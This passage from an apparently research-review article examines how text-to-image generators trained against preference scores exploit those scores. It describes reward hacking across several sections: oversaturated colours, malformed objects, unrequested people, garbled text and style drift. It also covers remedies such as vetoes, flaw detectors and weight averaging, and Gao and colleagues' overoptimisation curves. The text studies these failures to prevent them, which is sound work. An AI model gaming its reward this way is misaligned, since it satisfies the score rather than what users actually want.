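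The comparison with Direct-Align is the most useful part of the study because the two methods share the base model, the preference model and most of the training procedure. The share of excellent images was 3.9% with the plain score and 29.4% with the steered score. A preference model can evidently contain information that would improve a generator even when raising the preference model's overall score does not.

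However, the rating guidelines favoured SRPO. Annotators had to lower an image's realism rating by one level for each fault such as an oily surface, oversaturated colours, unnatural highlights at the edges of objects or overly simple textures, and SRPO was designed to remove this glossy look. An image also needed an excellent rating for realism to be rated excellent overall, though a user who wanted a vivid fantasy illustration might not mind the gloss. The test is therefore good evidence that SRPO made images more realistic, but weaker evidence that people in general would prefer them by so wide a margin.

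In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) also rewarded separate qualities, and trained a new score to do so. Annotators at Alibaba rated images from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on fit to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Their guidelines included 15 to 20 example images for each whole-number score on each quality. A 27-billion-parameter model learned to reason about an image and then predict how likely each rating was. A 9-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce those predictions without writing out the reasoning, which made it fast enough to use as a reward.

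The researchers trained an image generator by backpropagating gradients from the smaller model's scores, as ReFL does, but they carried the gradients back to earlier denoising steps. Over 10,000 training iterations, all four scores rose on prompts outside the training set. The scores for realism and aesthetics rose quickly, while those for fit to the prompt and physical plausibility rose more slowly.

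Professional annotators then compared the optimised generator with the version from before this training, on 400 of those prompts and without knowing which image was which. For each prompt they called the optimised image better, about the same or worse. Jin and colleagues report the net preference:

(better − worse) / (better + same + worse) = 41.3%

They don't report wins, ties and losses separately, but if each tie counts as half a win, the net figure gives a win rate of (1 + 0.413) / 2, or about 71%, however many ties there were. This is the largest improvement over a base model that any of these studies found from training in a blind side-by-side comparison, and it matches what selection achieved in 2023.

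The generator had already been trained on example images through supervised fine-tuning, so the gain didn't come merely from repairing an untuned model. However, Jin and colleagues developed the score and ran the test themselves, and they don't say how many annotators took part. If the annotators had learned the same guidelines as those who rated the training images, the test would measure agreement with Alibaba's standards more than the preferences of ordinary users.

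The researchers also did not train a second generator on a single overall score for comparison, so the success may be due to the four separate dimensions, the large and carefully checked set of ratings, the stronger underlying model or the training method. SRPO provides better evidence that the form of the reward matters, because Shen and colleagues changed little else.

### The Arena study

Ban and colleagues compare training with a preference score alone and training with additional checks in the most detail, and they also tested some of their generators with the public. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, with DiffusionNFT on 10,000 prompts from users of Arena's leaderboard. They ran each experiment with two preference scores, PickScore and Arena's own model.

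For the main comparison, each trained generator and the base model made images for 1,000 other prompts from the leaderboard. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged each pair twice, with the order of the images reversed, and a split verdict counted as half a win. GPT-5.4 repeated the judging, and no people were involved at this stage. The table shows win rates against the base model in percent, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

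| Reward | Arena's model, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by Gemini | Arena's model, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Preference score and checklist | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| Full recipe | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

When a preference score was the only reward, it kept rising throughout training, but neither judge rated the resulting images clearly better than the base model's. Gemini rated the generator trained on Arena's model about equal to the base model and the one trained on PickScore worse, while GPT-5.4 rated the PickScore generator about equal and the Arena one worse.

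These figures are probably a little high, because Ban and colleagues saved five versions of the generator during each run and reported the one that did best on the same 1,000 prompts. Choosing this way favours versions that did well partly by luck. They also ran each experiment only once, so we can't tell from the table how much the results depend on chance in training. On 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, which weren't used to choose the version, Gemini gave the preference-only generator a win rate of 52.7% and the full recipe 60.1%.

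The second row of the table adds the kind of checklist used in *Arena-T2I Hard*, and the reward is the share of its questions that a vision-language model answers with yes. The full recipe also discourages unrequested additions when a prompt calls for strict obedience, and it withholds the preference reward when it detects certain known faults. It also averages the weights of two generators trained with slightly different versions of the reward.

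The preference score was still essential. When Ban and colleagues trained the generator on the checklist alone, it won only about 37% of comparisons with the base model, according to both judges. Training on the checklist and a preference score together worked better than training on either alone. So the score did hold useful information, and the preference-only runs failed because nothing preserved the images' other qualities while the score improved their look.

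Adding more rewards did not make up for choosing the wrong ones. Ban and colleagues also tried the published recipe for DiffusionNFT, which trains in stages on PickScore, HPSv2, the CLIP score and automatic tests of object placement and legible text. The resulting model had a win rate against the base model of 29.0% when judged by Gemini and 39.6% when judged by GPT-5.4. The same algorithm succeeded with the full recipe, so the rewards must account for much of the difference.

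Preference training did more harm to a second base model, Ideogram-4. Ban and colleagues had found that training damaged its ability to render text, so they added a reward for legible text to every run. Generators trained with that reward and a preference score won between 26.6% and 40.3% of comparisons with the base model, depending on the score and the judge. Including the checklist and the limit on unrequested additions raised the win rate to between 52.5% and 62.3%. Ideogram-4 was the highest-rated open model on Arena's leaderboard before this training, so a flawed reward could do more damage to it.

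### What the public voted on

Ban and colleagues then entered the combined models in Arena's public leaderboard, which turns blind votes into ratings on the Elo scale. FLUX.2-dev was rated 1132.8. A version trained with the preference score, the checklist and the limit on additions reached 1190.3, and one trained with the full recipe reached 1202.1.

On this scale, a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

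1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The full recipe's 69-point lead therefore means people would choose its image over the base model's about 60% of the time. The ratings have margins of about 13 and 14 points, which puts the plausible range at roughly 57% to 62%, a real but moderate improvement. If the public voted on the version trained with Arena's model, the estimate lies between the two model judges' results for that version, 66.0% from Gemini and 57.2% from GPT-5.4.

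Ideogram-4's rating rose from 1204 to 1223.5, making it the highest-rated open model on the leaderboard in early September 2026. But a gain of 19.5 points corresponds to a win rate of only 53% against the version rated 1204.

These votes are stronger evidence than votes from a panel recruited by researchers, because the voters judged images made from their own prompts and didn't know that a test was under way. However, Arena runs the leaderboard, and its preference model had learned from earlier votes on the same site. The score was therefore predicting the tastes of the same population that later judged the images, on the kind of prompts they write. A developer whose users differ from Arena's should expect a smaller gain.

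The public never voted on a generator trained on the preference score alone. Ban and colleagues entered only their combined models, so the 69 points measure the effect of the full combination and can't be attributed to the preference score. The evidence that the score fails without the other checks comes entirely from Gemini and GPT-5.4. People might have rated the preference-only images more favourably, since an attractive picture can win a quick vote even when it leaves out something the prompt asked for. The closest human evidence is the vote in *Arena-T2I Hard*, where the generator trained on PickScore alone did about as well as its base model. However, that generator was smaller and trained with a different algorithm, and the vote didn't test Arena's own preference model.

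## What goes wrong when the score is pushed, and what helps?

As a generator's preference score rises, its images tend to develop oversaturated colours, malformed objects, content that nobody requested, or a drift in style. Researchers have tried a remedy for each of these failures, but models judged most of the results, and the few human studies are small.

### Saturated colours and the win-rate remedy

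When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO, the score kept rising, but image quality began to collapse around step 160 and the images became severely oversaturated. Training on UnifiedReward darkened the images more gradually. They attribute the deterioration to "illusory advantage", GRPO's magnification of tiny differences in score. HPSv2's scores varied less than UnifiedReward's and its images deteriorated sooner, as this explanation predicts, but a comparison of only two reward models is weak evidence.

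Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces each image's score with its win rate within the group. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of images made from the same prompt, and image i receives the reward

wᵢ = (number of other images that i beats) / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group, 8 in the main experiment. GRPO then normalises the win rates as it would normalise scores.

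Gemini 2.5 Pro graded images generated from 600 prompts by checking each against a list of requirements. The base model scored 61.3, the HPSv2 version 58.8, the UnifiedReward version 63.6 and the Pref-GRPO version 69.5. Pref-GRPO also came first on PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor, none of which it had trained on, and its sample images look neither oversaturated nor unnaturally dark. Wang and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the generators, but they had five annotators check Gemini's grading on 400 individual requirements, and its grades matched the majority verdict 83% of the time.

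Pref-GRPO changes the form of the reward and the model that supplies it. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates. This appears to have removed much of the darkening, judging by sample images, but raised the benchmark result only from 63.6 to 64.3. Most of Pref-GRPO's benchmark gain therefore seems to come from the pairwise model.

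The reason given probably doesn't explain why converting scores to win rates helps. In the earlier example of four images whose scores were only 0.01 apart, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalising them gives exactly the same advantages as the raw scores did, so a near-tie still counts as much as a clear difference. Win rates do limit the influence of outliers. With raw scores, an image that scores far above the rest of a group of eight can have an advantage of up to 2.65. With win rates, the best image's advantage is 1.53 however far ahead it is, provided every pair has a clear winner and the comparisons are consistent. Images with extreme scores are the most likely to exploit a flaw in the score, so this cap may explain some of the benefit.

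Win rates also preserve the order of the images. If the pairwise model consistently favoured dark pictures, Pref-GRPO would still make the output darker. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random to test robustness, the benchmark result fell only to 67.9. But random errors, unlike a consistent bias, tend to cancel out over many prompts.

The extra comparisons take time. A group of 8 images requires 28 comparisons, which raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With groups of 16, that time rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

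### Malformed objects

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that different rewards share. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, on three rewards: HPS, an object detector that checks for the requested objects, and a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the text. A further run combined HPS with the object detector. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, while the object detector and the text-match model produced simpler scenes centred on the objects.

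Every run also produced malformed objects, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The evidence is a set of sample images, with no count of flaws before and after training.

To test whether the scores reflected such flaws, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed picture for the same prompt, labelled using human judgments. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. ImageReward did so in 66%, or 68% if its seven ties count as half, and the LAION aesthetic predictor in only 42%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and the text-match model did in 149.

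In one pair of images showing shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave the clean image a cosine of 0.329 and the flawed one 0.336. With a scale factor of about 100, that gap means HPS predicts people would choose the flawed image two times out of three.

These results show that the rewards do little to discourage malformed objects, but not that training made them more common, since Janus-Pro may have produced many of them before training.

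As a remedy, Hong and colleagues added a flaw detector called ArtifactReward. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and its score is

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The model itself stays unchanged. An automatic procedure improves the wording of the question by collecting images that the current wording gets wrong, generating revised wordings and keeping those that work best. This needed only about 200 labelled images.

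The flaw detector scored the clean image higher in 80% of the 202 pairs. That figure may be too high, because Hong and colleagues don't say whether they tested the question on different images from the ones they used to improve it.

They then repeated each training run with the flaw detector added to the reward. The table shows how realistic GPT-4o rated the resulting images on a benchmark called WISE. The figures for the larger model come from the supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*.

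| Reward | 1 billion parameters | With flaw detector | 7 billion parameters | With flaw detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Text-match model | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism rose in every case, but GPT-4o's ratings of attractiveness fell from 0.653 to 0.582 when the flaw detector was added to HPS on the larger model. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour. They didn't ask people to compare the trained generators, and GPT-4o may judge realism in some of the same ways as the flaw detector, since both are general-purpose models.

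HPS alone raised the smaller model's realism above the base model's but lowered the larger model's. Apparently, a reward that helps a weak generator can damage a stronger one. ImageReward similarly helped Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023 but badly hurt Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in 2026.

### Unrequested people, garbled text and drifting style

Some failures are well-formed images that ignore what the user wanted. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a preference model from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The preference model scores an image's latent, the compressed version that the generator works on before a decoder turns it into pixels. Skipping the decoder cut peak training memory by about half compared with HPSv3.

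When Liu, Yang and colleagues trained the same generator against this score, PickScore, the held-out score, rose at first, then levelled off or fell. By step 780, sample images showed people in scenes whose prompts mentioned none, and prompts that specified no style often produced anime or illustrations. The researchers noticed that the preference model tends to give higher scores to images containing people, which would explain the extra people.

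Ban and colleagues saw the style drift the other way. They audited 205 failures from a version of FLUX.2-dev trained on a preference score, a checklist and a limit on unrequested additions. The generator repeatedly added unrequested garbled text, such as strings of letters on a napkin, and replaced requested styles with cinematic photorealism. For example, when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration in the style of the artist Elsa Beskow, the image looked more like a photograph.

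One reward pushed images towards anime and another towards photographs, so the direction of drift seems to depend on each score's biases. A fixed rule against one style would therefore help with some scores but not others.

### Arena's gates and one-sided veto

Ban and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to check for both flaws during training. It can spot garbled text in a single image. Excessive photorealism is a matter of degree, so it judges this by comparing the image with one the base model made from the same prompt.

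A check is useful only if the flaw it detects conflicts with the prompt. For example, photorealism isn't a flaw when the user asks for a photograph. Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each prompt with the checks that applied, and these labels switch each check on or off.

When an applicable check finds a flaw, it vetoes the preference reward:

z̄ = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference score, which is positive for images that score above the batch average. The number v is 1 if an applicable check finds a flaw and 0 otherwise. A flawed image with z = 2 therefore gets 0, while one with z = −0.5 keeps its −0.5. A clean image keeps its z.

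The veto can remove a reward but never grant one. If images earned a reward for passing the checks, the generator would be trained to pass them, and it could do so by making dull pictures that contain nothing resembling text or by learning to fool the model that does the checking.

Adding the checks to the reward also lets a high preference score offset a failed check. Suppose a flawed image has a preference score of 3 and gets −1 from the check, while a clean one has a preference score of 0.5 and gets 0.5 from the check. The flawed image ranks higher, with a total of 2 against 1. Under the veto, it ranks lower, with 0 against 0.5.

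The table shows win rates against the base model, in percent. All four versions include the preference score, the checklist and the limit on additions.

| Treatment of the flaw checks | Arena's model, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by Gemini | Arena's model, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| Checks added as a reward | 52.6 | 41.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
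| One-sided veto | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Average of the no-check and veto versions | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

With Arena's preference model, the veto scored 63.5% and the added reward 52.6%, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The gap was larger with PickScore. Ban and colleagues gave the added reward the same weight as the other rewards and didn't try a smaller weight, which might have narrowed the gap. They also ran each version only once.

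However, the veto did no better than leaving the checks out, though it changed which kinds of comparison the generator won. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3% without the checks, and faithfulness to the prompt for 16%, up from 9%. The checks seem to have reduced the flaws they targeted, while the generator did worse in other respects.

Gates made a clear difference in some cases. Applying the veto to every prompt lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 55.9% with Arena's model but left it almost unchanged with PickScore. A separate gate applies the limit on unrequested additions only to prompts that call for strict obedience, since adding flowers is a reasonable artistic choice when someone asks for a country road in an Impressionist style. This gate raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with Arena's model and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore. All these figures come from Gemini.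 Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts as strict or not, and their labels matched the automatic ones 89.5% of the time.

Such checks cover only flaws that someone has already noticed. When Ban and colleagues trained Ideogram-4, they saw no clear pattern of reward hacking, so they had no specific flaw to veto.

### Why combined scores can fail together

The idea behind combining scores is that an image which fools one score may not fool the others. This works if the scores make different mistakes. Suppose each of n scores equals an image's true quality plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

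σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging four scores halves the typical error of a single score if their errors are unrelated, but reduces it by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If none of the four scores penalises a particular flaw, no weighted average of them will. Optimisation makes matters worse because it favours images that the combined score overrates, and those are the ones on which the individual scores err in the same direction.

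In the 202 pairs, HPS could barely distinguish clean images from flawed ones, and the object detector usually gave both the same score, so the sum of the two rewards detected malformed objects poorly. Combining them still offset some of their separate biases. With the combined reward, GPT-4o rated the larger Janus-Pro's realism at 0.570, higher than with either reward alone, but the malformed objects remained.

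Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they added the CLIP score to HPSv2. The benchmark result rose from 58.8 to 61.8, barely above the base model's 61.3, and the sample images were still somewhat oversaturated. In the human votes from *Arena-T2I Hard*, a sum of four preference scores did worse than PickScore alone.

Preference scores such as PickScore and HPSv2 are likely to share blind spots, because both models start from CLIP, use downsized images and learn from votes on early generators. If both images in a pair had malformed hands, as was common then, neither model could learn from that vote that malformed hands matter. It is more promising to combine a preference score with a reward that measures something different, such as a checklist of the prompt's requirements or a detector for a known flaw, than with another preference score.

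### Penalties, early stopping and other general measures

Some measures don't require knowing the flaw in advance. A KL penalty limits how far the generator can move from its original model, and therefore how much it can exploit any flaw. In the Flow-GRPO experiment on PickScore, it prevented the outputs from collapsing into one style. Liu, Yang and colleagues report that a KL penalty, a pre-training loss and limits on the size of each update all delayed reward hacking, but they give no figures. A delay helps if training ends before the failures appear. But a KL penalty doesn't correct the score, so the generator can still exploit flaws within the distance the penalty allows.

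Early stopping can help because the worst damage usually comes late. Ending the HPSv2 run before step 160 would have avoided the collapse. But the score keeps rising even as the results get worse, so the developer needs another judge to decide when to stop. Early stopping also can't produce an improvement if training on the reward never led to one. Ban and colleagues used Gemini to choose among versions saved every 30 steps, and the best one trained on Arena's preference model alone was only about equal to the base model.

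Two generators can be combined after training by averaging their weights. Ban and colleagues took two versions of the base model, one trained with the veto and one trained without the flaw checks, and averaged their weight changes equally. Out of 1,000 prompts, the version without the checks clearly lost to the base model on 204 and the veto version clearly lost to it on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92. The averaged model had a higher win rate than either version, as the table shows.

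Averaging the two best versions from a single run gave 64.4% with Arena's model and 56.1% with PickScore, compared with 66.0% and 62.6% for averaging the two different recipes, all judged by Gemini. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from combining generators that learned different things. Averaging requires no further training, but it doesn't correct a fault that both original models share. The model that gained 69 points in Arena's public votes was also an averaged one.

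The most direct remedy is to collect human judgments of the optimised generator's images and retrain the preference model on those judgments. Christiano and colleagues called for this kind of continuing feedback in 2017, but research on images has only partly followed their advice. HPSv3++ was trained on new comparisons of images by Qwen-Image, the kind of generator it was later used to train, but annotators judged the images before that training. Arena's flaw checks target an optimised generator's failures, but they cover only two flaws and don't change the preference model. Repeated rounds of voting and retraining would be expensive, and the argument for them is stronger than the evidence that they work in image generation.

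### Manifold drift as a proposed cause

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general explanation. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrangements. Mathematicians often picture this part as a thin surface, or manifold, inside a much larger space. Pre-training teaches a generator to turn noise into points on this surface. Manifold drift occurs when optimisation moves some outputs off the surface, into regions where the generator has learned little about what an image should look like.

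In theory, the penalised objective rules this out. Its exact solution multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the score, so an image with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability afterwards. Practical methods instead adjust the network that turns noise into images, and that adjustment alone doesn't keep the resulting images on the surface.

Han and colleagues prove that an output leaves the surface if a small enough training step pushes it partly at right angles to the surface. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in real training. The definition is also idealised, because a smooth flow that starts from ordinary random noise gives every region of the space some probability, however small. For real generators, drift therefore means moving towards images that the base model would almost never make.

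Their main example is FlowDPO, a version of direct preference optimisation for flow matching. It lowers the generator's error in reproducing the preferred image of a pair relative to its error on the rejected one. The generator can therefore do well simply by getting worse at the rejected image, and many of the ways to do so lead off the surface. The proposed remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term that depends only on the preferred image. The version used in the experiments has the loss

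τ · log(1 + exp((Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ) + exp((1 − t)² · ℓ_w/τ))

Here ℓ_w is the generator's error on the preferred image. Δ_w and Δ_l are its errors on the preferred and rejected images, each minus the base model's error on the same image. The noise level t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished image, and τ sets how strongly the largest term dominates. If the generator gets worse at the rejected image, the first exponential shrinks, but the second stays large unless the generator reproduces the preferred image well.

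Han and colleagues first tested this on a curved surface in three dimensions, where they could measure drift exactly. They treated two bumps on the surface as preferred. The table shows where 10,000 samples from each trained generator ended up.

| Method | In the preferred regions | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with a KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% |
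| Training on preferred examples only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% |

With a weak constraint, FlowDPO's samples reached the preferred regions but left the surface completely. A KL penalty kept most samples on the surface but removed much of the improvement. Simply training on the preferred examples did nearly as well as ThermoDPO.

The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on preference pairs for rendering text. FlowDPO raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered HPSv3, which was held out in this experiment, from 8.68 to 6.83. ThermoDPO raised text accuracy to 0.87 and HPSv3 to 9.46. Training on the preferred images alone raised text accuracy less, to 0.74, but HPSv3 slightly more, to 9.59.

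In a human study with 30 prompts, people generally preferred the visual quality of ThermoDPO's images to that of the alternatives, but the results for text accuracy were closer. With so few prompts, and ignoring ties, a method would have to win about 68% of them for the result to differ clearly from an even split.

None of these experiments used a learned preference score as the training reward. Han and colleagues expect drift to be hard to notice with PickScore, because it measures the quality of the whole image, whereas a text-accuracy reward measures only the lettering. Manifold drift can't account for every failure. The base model can already draw people, anime and photographs, so a generator that adds them unasked is still on the surface but in the wrong part of it, and an anchor to realistic images wouldn't necessarily bring it back. Drift is a better explanation for malformed objects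 and strange textures.

### Rewards checked by a program

Another approach is to replace learned judges with requirements that a program can check. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) generate scenes of coloured circles, squares and triangles, then turn facts about each scene into a prompt, such as a request for two green squares above a red circle. Because each prompt describes a scene that exists, its requirements never contradict one another.

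To score a generated image, the program finds regions of each colour, classifies their outlines and tests every requirement. For one group of shapes to be left of another, the score is

min(1, max(0, d/m))

where d is how far the first group's average position lies to the left of the second's, and m is the required margin. An image that achieves half the margin gets half the credit, which gives the generator something to improve on before it gets the whole scene right. Further rules lower the reward if the generator satisfies the easy requirements and neglects the rest.

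Scoring with fixed rules instead of a neural network leaves no learned preferences to exploit, although the rules can have loopholes too. The main limitation is scope, because a program that can count squares still can't tell whether a portrait is flattering.

Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on 100,000 of the easier tasks. The share of test scenes it got entirely right rose from 2.8% to 28.3%. On 160 ordinary prompts from other benchmarks, human annotators also preferred the trained generator to the base model in 71.6% of comparisons (uncertainty range 66% to 77%).

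That is as large as the gain people saw from Z-Reward, although no preference score was involved. Three of the four benchmarks behind the 160 prompts mainly test objects, counts, positions or legible text, which suits this kind of training. But the trained generator also won 75.0% of comparisons on the fourth, DrawBench, which is more varied. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a lot of room to improve at following instructions, so a stronger generator might gain less.

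Li and colleagues also combined the programmatic reward with the reward from GenEval2, a benchmark of prompt-following, and compared the resulting generator with one trained on the GenEval2 reward alone. On the same 160 prompts, people preferred the output of the generator trained on both rewards 58.6% of the time, with a range of 53% to 65%.

Training on flat shapes slightly lowered the generator's average HPSv2.1 and LAION aesthetic scores, and in one sample the generator drew a vase without any shading. The program had measured what it was designed to measure, but it didn't reward shading, and none of the training scenes needed any. Adding the GenEval2 reward, whose prompts name real objects, restored the shading in that sample and raised both average scores.

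## How far can a score be optimised before the gains stop being real?

Researchers would need human judgments at many stages of optimisation to find where real gains stop, and many judgments at each stage because the differences between stages are small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting all these judgments by using a model in place of the people.

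### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues started with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human choices between answers to written instructions. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth, so the answer with the higher gold score in any pair counted as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these choices. Each smaller model served as the proxy reward for a language model, and the researchers could compute the gold score at any stage without asking people to judge the answers.

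As optimisation proceeded, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, these formulas fit the average gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The number α sets how fast real gains grow at first, and β sets how fast they erode. Both depend on the proxy and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

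Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The best-of-n gain is then largest at d = α/(2β) = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 candidates per prompt.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 4 candidates already achieves almost two-thirds of the largest possible gain, and the gain barely changes between 64 and 1,000 candidates. Losing the whole gain would take 24 million candidates per prompt. On these figures, a developer would rarely overoptimise by selection alone, which fits the human tests in which people liked images selected from 64 or 100 candidates.

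The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gain falls to zero at about 55 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. A divergence of ten nats is extreme for best-of-n but may be modest for reinforcement learning. When compared at the same proxy score, the two methods gave much more similar results, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak gold score.

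Larger proxies led to less overoptimisation, with β falling smoothly as proxy size increased. Using a larger language model made little difference. One with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping. It ended the run at an earlier point on the curve but didn't raise the gold score at that point. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

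The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions. One question in the experiment was a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55.

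### Why the gains shrink and then reverse

Some loss is unavoidable with any imperfect score, because choosing high-scoring outputs also means choosing overrated ones. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves. The share of any rise in score that is real is then

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of a rise in score that is real improvement is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. A rise of 10 points would contain 8 points of real improvement. This share stays the same however far the score rises, so errors of this kind can't make the gold score fall.

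Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Colour saturation could work the same way in images. Voters may prefer more saturation within the range they saw but dislike it beyond that range, as in the run on HPSv2 that ended in severe oversaturation.

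If so, retraining the proxy on new choices should help. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If k rounds together cover a distance d, the gain becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round that goes 55 nats from the base model gains nothing. Splitting the same d into two rounds gains 2.6 points, and four rounds gain 5.1. Each doubling of the rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. These figures are predictions from the fitted formula, which must break down when the rounds become very short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

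### The same curve with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this rise and fall in 2020, when labellers judged their text summarisers. Halving the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.10 to 0.05 let a summariser move 19 nats from its starting point instead of 3.8. They also published samples from a summariser that had moved 250 nats, a distance no feasible best-of-n could reach. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Many other samples also called someone stubborn and ended by begging for help, whatever the post was about, but they still conveyed the rough gist.

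Moderate optimisation produced real gains. A summariser trained against a later version of the reward model moved 18 nats from its starting point, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

The labellers' judgments also support Gao and colleagues' comparison of methods. At the same average reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the base model. Stiennon and colleagues also used either a reward model or ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference, to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE, so the reward model's scores could be optimised further before quality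 declined.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found a similar curve when crowdworkers judged answers to general instructions. They trained a reward model on crowdworkers' choices between answers to 10,000 instructions, then optimised a 7-billion-parameter language model against it using several methods. As the reward rose, the language model's win rate against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, rose and then fell.

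Before optimisation, the language model won 44% of these comparisons. Best-of-16 won 51%, and best-of-1,024 also won about 51%, so 64 times as many candidates brought no visible improvement. Reinforcement learning won 55% at its best.

The closest human evidence on images comes from the RAFT experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in which the win rate against the base model fell with each further round. The three measurements show no earlier rise, but they are too few to establish whether a gentler version of the same training would have helped at first.

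### How closely a gold model resembles a person

A gold model is more consistent than people are. In Gao and colleagues' data, the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as the preferred one. People often disagree about which answer is better, even after training. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

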